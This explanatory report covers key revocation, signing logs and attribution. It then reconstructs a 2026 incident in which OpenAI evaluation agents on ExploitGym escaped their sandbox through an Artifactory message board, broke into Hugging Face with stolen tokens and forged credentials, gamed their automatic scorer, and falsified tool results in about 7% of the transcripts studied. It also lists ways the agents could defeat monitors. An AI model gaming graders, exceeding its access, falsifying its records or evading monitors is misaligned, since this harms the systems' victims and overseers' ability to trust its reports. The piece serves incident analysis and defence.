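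Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. It later told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. In the email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Nikon said the credentials on images signed with those certificates "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their evidence too, because nothing in a signature distinguished a real photograph from the pug image. Trusted timestamps couldn't have kept the early pictures' credentials reliable, since the fault had been there from the first day.

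If a later software update had introduced the fault, Nikon could have kept the older certificates valid for pictures taken before the update, but it would have needed a reliable date for each picture. Canon's system for news organisations, announced in 2026, uses outside timestamping authorities, and Canon warns that a camera's internal clock may be wrong.

The revocation was also incomplete in practice. PetaPixel reported that the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they kept accepting Horshack's picture until he forced them to check. Owners who didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's online service could also keep signing new pictures, because the camera deleted its certificate only when it connected.

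### What revocation and rotation can do

Revoking a key signals to other parties that they should stop accepting it. This limits further harm but can't show who made existing signatures. The purchasing company revoked its key on 12 March, but the auditor couldn't use the revocation to determine who had signed the 3 March payment.

The revocation notice can at least help the auditor date the doubtful period. Under RFC 5280, the main internet standard for certificates, the authority can include the known or suspected date of the key's compromise in the notice. For the purchasing company, this would be 24 February. Anyone who checked only the revocation date would wrongly trust signatures from the 16 days between the two dates.

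Revocation also has to reach every system that might still accept the key. When Microsoft revoked the 2016 key, it had to clear stored data in other systems too. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry about issuing, updating and revoking agents' keys. They suggested that SCIM, a standard companies use to create and delete accounts across several systems, might also be used to revoke agents' identities.

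Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. If the purchasing company had replaced its key on 1 March and the bank had stopped accepting the old one, the doubtful period for the old key would have ended before the payment, and the copy in the backup couldn't have signed the disputed request.

Microsoft's experience shows that replacing a key isn't enough if systems still accept the old one. The company changed these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a change contributed to a large outage. It didn't withdraw the 2016 key, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended automatic rotation, for example every month, and separate keys for each customer. With separate keys, a single theft would put fewer records in doubt.

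### Signing old records again

The company can also sign its old records with a new key. If it does this while the old key is still secret and an outsider timestamps the result, a later theft can't affect those records. RFC 4998, an IETF standard from 2007, defines a way to renew the timestamps on an archive before the old ones become unreliable.

Signing records again after a theft is much less useful. If the company signs its whole archive on 13 March, the new signature shows only what the archive contained that day. A record that the thief forged and inserted on 5 March would also receive a valid new signature.

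To check the 3,400 doubtful payments, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the old key. It could match each payment to an invoice and ask the supplier to confirm that the money was due. Most payments would probably pass, and the company and the supplier could sign a joint statement covering them. These checks wouldn't prove which session sent each request, but they would leave the auditor with fewer unexplained payments.

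### Logs of how the key was used

A log of key use can sometimes help determine whether the session or a thief made a signature. Suppose the company's key is in a signing service that records every signature it makes, and a thief signs the £18,400 request with a copy of the key on another computer. The bank has a valid signature, but the signing service has no entry for it. If the session had signed the request, there would almost certainly be an entry, so its absence is strong evidence of a forgery.

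The Cyber Safety Review Board describes a similar method at Google, which gives each credential it issues a unique number and saves that number in a database. Google can then reject a credential whose number isn't in the database, even if the signature is valid. The Board notes that outside services that rely on a cloud provider's tokens can't do this. The bank likewise couldn't check the purchasing company's log before each payment, but an auditor could compare the two sets of records afterwards.

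Some cloud providers also put private details in their tokens so they can spot forged tokens that lack those details. The Board warns that an attacker may notice the details and copy them.

None of this helps if the intruder sent the signing request from inside the runtime, because the signing service would then have a normal log entry for it.

Logs of key use need to last longer than the key, because a company may discover a theft long after it happened. The Board recommends keeping records of all access to a key while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It suggests ten years or more for some of the most valuable logs.

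### False claims of theft

A company that regrets a payment can claim that a thief made it. It can also publish its own key to support the claim, a trick Bohm and colleagues described. An employee who has committed fraud might leak the key for the same reason, so that thousands of other people could be suspects.

Publishing the key on 4 March wouldn't explain a request the bank had timestamped the day before, so the company would also have to claim that the key was stolen earlier. It could choose any date since January if the key lasted a year, but with the ten-minute key it would have to claim that the theft happened in the three minutes before the payment.

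The company may be telling the truth even if investigators find no evidence of the theft. Microsoft couldn't show how it lost a key that somebody had certainly stolen. Suppose half of real thefts leave no trace that investigators can find, while an invented theft never leaves one. Finding no trace then only doubles the odds that the company invented the theft. If an outside service had logged all access to the key, and only one real theft in 20 left no trace in those logs, finding no trace would multiply the odds by 20. The logs have to be outside the company's control, because a company willing to invent a theft could also invent the evidence for it.

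The auditor can also look at what the supposed thief did. A thief who held the key for a week would probably have made more than one payment, and would have sent the money somewhere he could collect it. A single payment that settled the company's own debt would suggest that the company made it. The auditor can also check whether the company reported the theft before or after the supplier refused to return the money. A late report can still be honest, though. Microsoft learned of its loss only after a customer noticed strange activity in the customer's own mailboxes.

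The bank and the company could avoid much of this argument by agreeing in advance that the company is responsible for every request signed before it reports a theft. The company would then gain nothing by inventing a theft after the payment. This rule is reasonable for a business that can protect its keys, but it would make the victim of an undetected theft pay for the thief's requests. It would decide only who bears the loss, so an employee accused of sending the £18,400 would still need evidence of who used the key.

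## How were the responsible agents identified in the intrusions of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating the agents internally on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had left out many of the safeguards it uses for customers. For about a week, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

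Each agent was one run of a model on one task, and therefore one instance. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. They reached the internet through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them, and contacted one another by using it as a message board.

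### From the intrusion to the link

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alarm about its own research systems |
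| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' involvement |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Neither description fitted the main model, which only a small number of OpenAI staff could use.

The alarm on 19 July had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI examined an outside storage account where the agents had been leaving files. The account belonged to a customer whose login details had leaked. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname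 (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the same moment from a talk OpenAI gave in August, when the company discovered its responsibility by asking for the credentials to be revoked and learning that they already had been.

These clues differ in strength. Credentials of this kind are long random strings, so two investigations wouldn't find the same two by chance. But the match showed only that both companies were looking at the same stolen credentials. The agents had put some of their stolen material in public datasets, where another intruder could have picked it up. The hostname pointed more directly to OpenAI, though an attacker could have planted it. Together, the clues were strong evidence that OpenAI's systems were responsible, but none was an agent identifier, so OpenAI had to find the models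 and individual runs in its own records.

The matching evidence had been on OpenAI's server for nine days. The company's chronology shows that agents posted working Hugging Face credentials on the message board at 05:04 UTC on 11 July.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made Artifactory unavailable, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. The responders had identified the right evaluation two weeks before the intrusion, but the incident-response leaders didn't yet understand the message board's significance.

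### Credentials that pointed to the wrong party

OpenAI had designed the agents' environment partly so that it could attribute their network activity. But many research workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the credential which agent had left a message or fetched a file. The purchasing company's shared account created the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. Here, singling out one agent among 1,200 takes just over ten bits of information.

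OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July as a security fix. On the rebuilt server, agents could still post under any name, and one wrote in its reasoning that the board was unauthenticated. Removing a shared credential helps an auditor only if each run then gets its own credential.

At Hugging Face, the credentials belonged to real people. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' access tokens that had leaked onto the internet, and shared them on the board. Anything an agent did with one of these tokens would appear under the owner's account, so an investigator who trusted the account name would have suspected an innocent customer. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the safety organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,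 reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an agent that chose one stolen token over others because its owner's account looked more established.

Network addresses could be misleading in the same way, because the agents sent some requests through a sandbox that an unrelated customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company.

During the July activity, agents obtained the signing key for Artifactory's administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator token. Artifactory accepted the token because its signature was valid, but the signature didn't identify the model or run that had used the key. An auditor who attributed the token to the agents that first obtained the key would have blamed the wrong model. Revoking the key after the theft would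 have prevented its reuse, but OpenAI hadn't yet discovered the theft.

Hugging Face's signatures became unreliable too. On 12 July, an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a private file from a user's account.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

By 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. It ran AI agents over the log to build a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of days.

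A fuller report followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its total of about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The actions came from logs that the intruder had left on a code sandbox. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

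| Day in July | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

More than a quarter of the actions came before the agents entered the production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face's own servers would probably have recorded little of this preparation, so the intruder's logs were valuable. Relying on them was also risky, because an intruder can edit its own logs, and they cover only what passed through that sandbox.

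The clusters don't correspond to agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. If the logs covered all of them, each would average about nine clusters and 25 actions. The passage Schneier quotes refers throughout to "the agent", as if there had been only one. Hugging Face could reconstruct what happened and in what order, but matching each action to an instance required OpenAI's records.

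### Telling 1,200 agents apart

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the main message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, most of which came from a search for ExploitGym runs that mentioned the board's location. The search returned 1,074 runs of the research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits the investigators' estimate of roughly 1,200 agents on the board.

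The agents made up their own names, often from their task numbers. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task chose a name that also began with PHASEONE. The investigators at first thought PHASEONE meant a stage in a joint project.

To find out who had really written a message, investigators searched the transcripts for the action that posted it. In a test on 100 randomly chosen messages, they found the exact action for 93 and the probable author, but not the action, for six more. They could not identify an author for the remaining message. Given the sample size, the true share of messages with no identifiable author could be as high as about 5%.

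This worked only after OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set of transcripts. The investigators had started with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In that set, they could trace only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face to the agents that wrote them, although OpenAI later traced six.

Some of the missing records are relevant to what counts as an instance. An agent's container (its isolated working environment) sometimes reset, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier state and wiped the latest part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. As with a regenerated chat reply, the surviving branch had no record of what the other branch had done.

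Agents also started background programs that posted messages automatically. One such message appeared about three and a half hours after the last entry in the agent's transcript. The auditor can attribute it only by finding the earlier action that started the program.

The transcripts gave start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from points in the transcripts where the real time happened to appear. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. This is accurate enough to follow an attack over several days. It wouldn't be enough to trace the £18,400 payment, because an error of 12 seconds either way leaves a 24-second window, in which the purchasing sessions make about 77 tool calls.

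The investigators had nearly complete transcripts, so they could follow a discovery from one agent to another. One agent found the leaked tokens and, the next morning, a way to read data from a Hugging Face server. A second reproduced the method and shared it, and a third was the first to run commands there. No single agent was responsible for the whole intrusion. The count of 700 participating agents uses a broad definition that includes agents that only searched the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials.

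Hugging Face believed that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions. With access to the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. When an AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents, this was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators caution that they had no time to check these classifications carefully and that the two motives often overlapped.

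The agents also had trouble attributing messages to one another. On 13 July, one accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began publishing a public key beside their name and signing their messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the board's readable messages. Nobody had verified the names when the keys first appeared, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

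### How many transcripts were false?

The investigators reported that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7.4%, contained at least one tool call whose recorded command or result differed from what had really happened. Secondary accounts say that agents falsified 7% of the transcripts, but this doesn't mean that those transcripts were entirely false. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments like this.

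OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the sample consists mostly of those that found the message board, where others were sharing tools for falsifying records. The 7% figure is therefore not an error rate for AI logs in general. It is probably too low even for this group, because the AI classifier missed several cases that the investigators knew about, and a skilful falsification would be harder to spot. The investigators found no agent that had successfully rewritten earlier entries in its real transcript by 13 July, but they couldn't rule it out.

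OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two accounts may refer to different logs or different runs. To settle this, an auditor would need a record that the agents could not alter.

The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They did not alter their written reasoning, which often described the falsification openly. An agent trying to deceive a human auditor might be more careful.

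The investigators could request data from OpenAI but couldn't search its systems themselves or run the research model. OpenAI told them that the transcripts were unredacted. It could remove non-public information from their published report, although they say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it left out the later attack on OpenAI's own servers.

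The investigators also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

The copy of the message board may also be inaccurate, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the system to change or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed or deleted any, but they had no earlier copy to compare it with.

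### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI took much longer to discover another intrusion. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. If a portal kept its access logs for only 30 days, the logs from 18 June would have been gone by August, leaving nothing to compare with OpenAI's records.

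In July, Anthropic disclosed three breaches by its own models. A developer can trace a breach to the agent responsible more easily than a victim can, because the developer can start from the transcript of a run. A victim may have only the name of a stolen account or the network address of an uninvolved company.

### Which measures would have shortened the search?

| Measure | How it could have helped | How the agents could have defeated it |
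|---|---|---|
| Searching internal systems for other companies' credentials | It could have found the Hugging Face credentials on 11 July | By disguising them, as some agents did to get past Hugging Face's scanner |
| A separate credential for each run | Artifactory's log could have distinguished the agents | By sharing credentials, or issuing new ones after gaining administrator control |
| A log of outgoing requests, with a run ID | OpenAI could have matched Hugging Face's records to particular runs | By finding a route around the logging software |
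| Hashes of the logs held by an outsider | They would show whether anyone had changed the message board before 20 July | By writing false entries in the first place |
| Signed receipts from Hugging Face | They would prove which requests arrived and when | By using a stolen token, so that the receipt names its owner |
| Automatic review of agents' reasoning | It could have raised an alarm before the intrusion | By keeping their plans out of the reasoning |

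Comparing stolen credentials earlier would have saved the most time. The connection was made nine days after the first theft of Hugging Face's production credentials, but only about one day after OpenAI's alarm. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could safely have published hashes of the tokens it had already revoked, because the tokens were long and random. If OpenAI had searched its message board for matches that day, it could have made the connection four days earlier.

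Better instance identifiers wouldn't have helped Hugging Face work out whom to contact, because an agent that uses stolen accounts can leave out its own identifier. Inside OpenAI, however, a run ID on every message and outgoing request would have made the later investigation much faster. The investigators didn't receive a nearly complete set of transcripts until 15 August, 26 days after the companies made the link.

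The software that adds the run ID would have to run outside the machine the agent uses. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so they could have read any key kept there or changed any log. Keeping the key in protected hardware wouldn't alone have stopped them from using it.

OpenAI says that its current system for reviewing reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The claim is plausible for these agents because Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. OpenAI also plans tools that can find and stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task. Staff would still have to act on an alert, and in June those who had identified the right evaluation let it continue.
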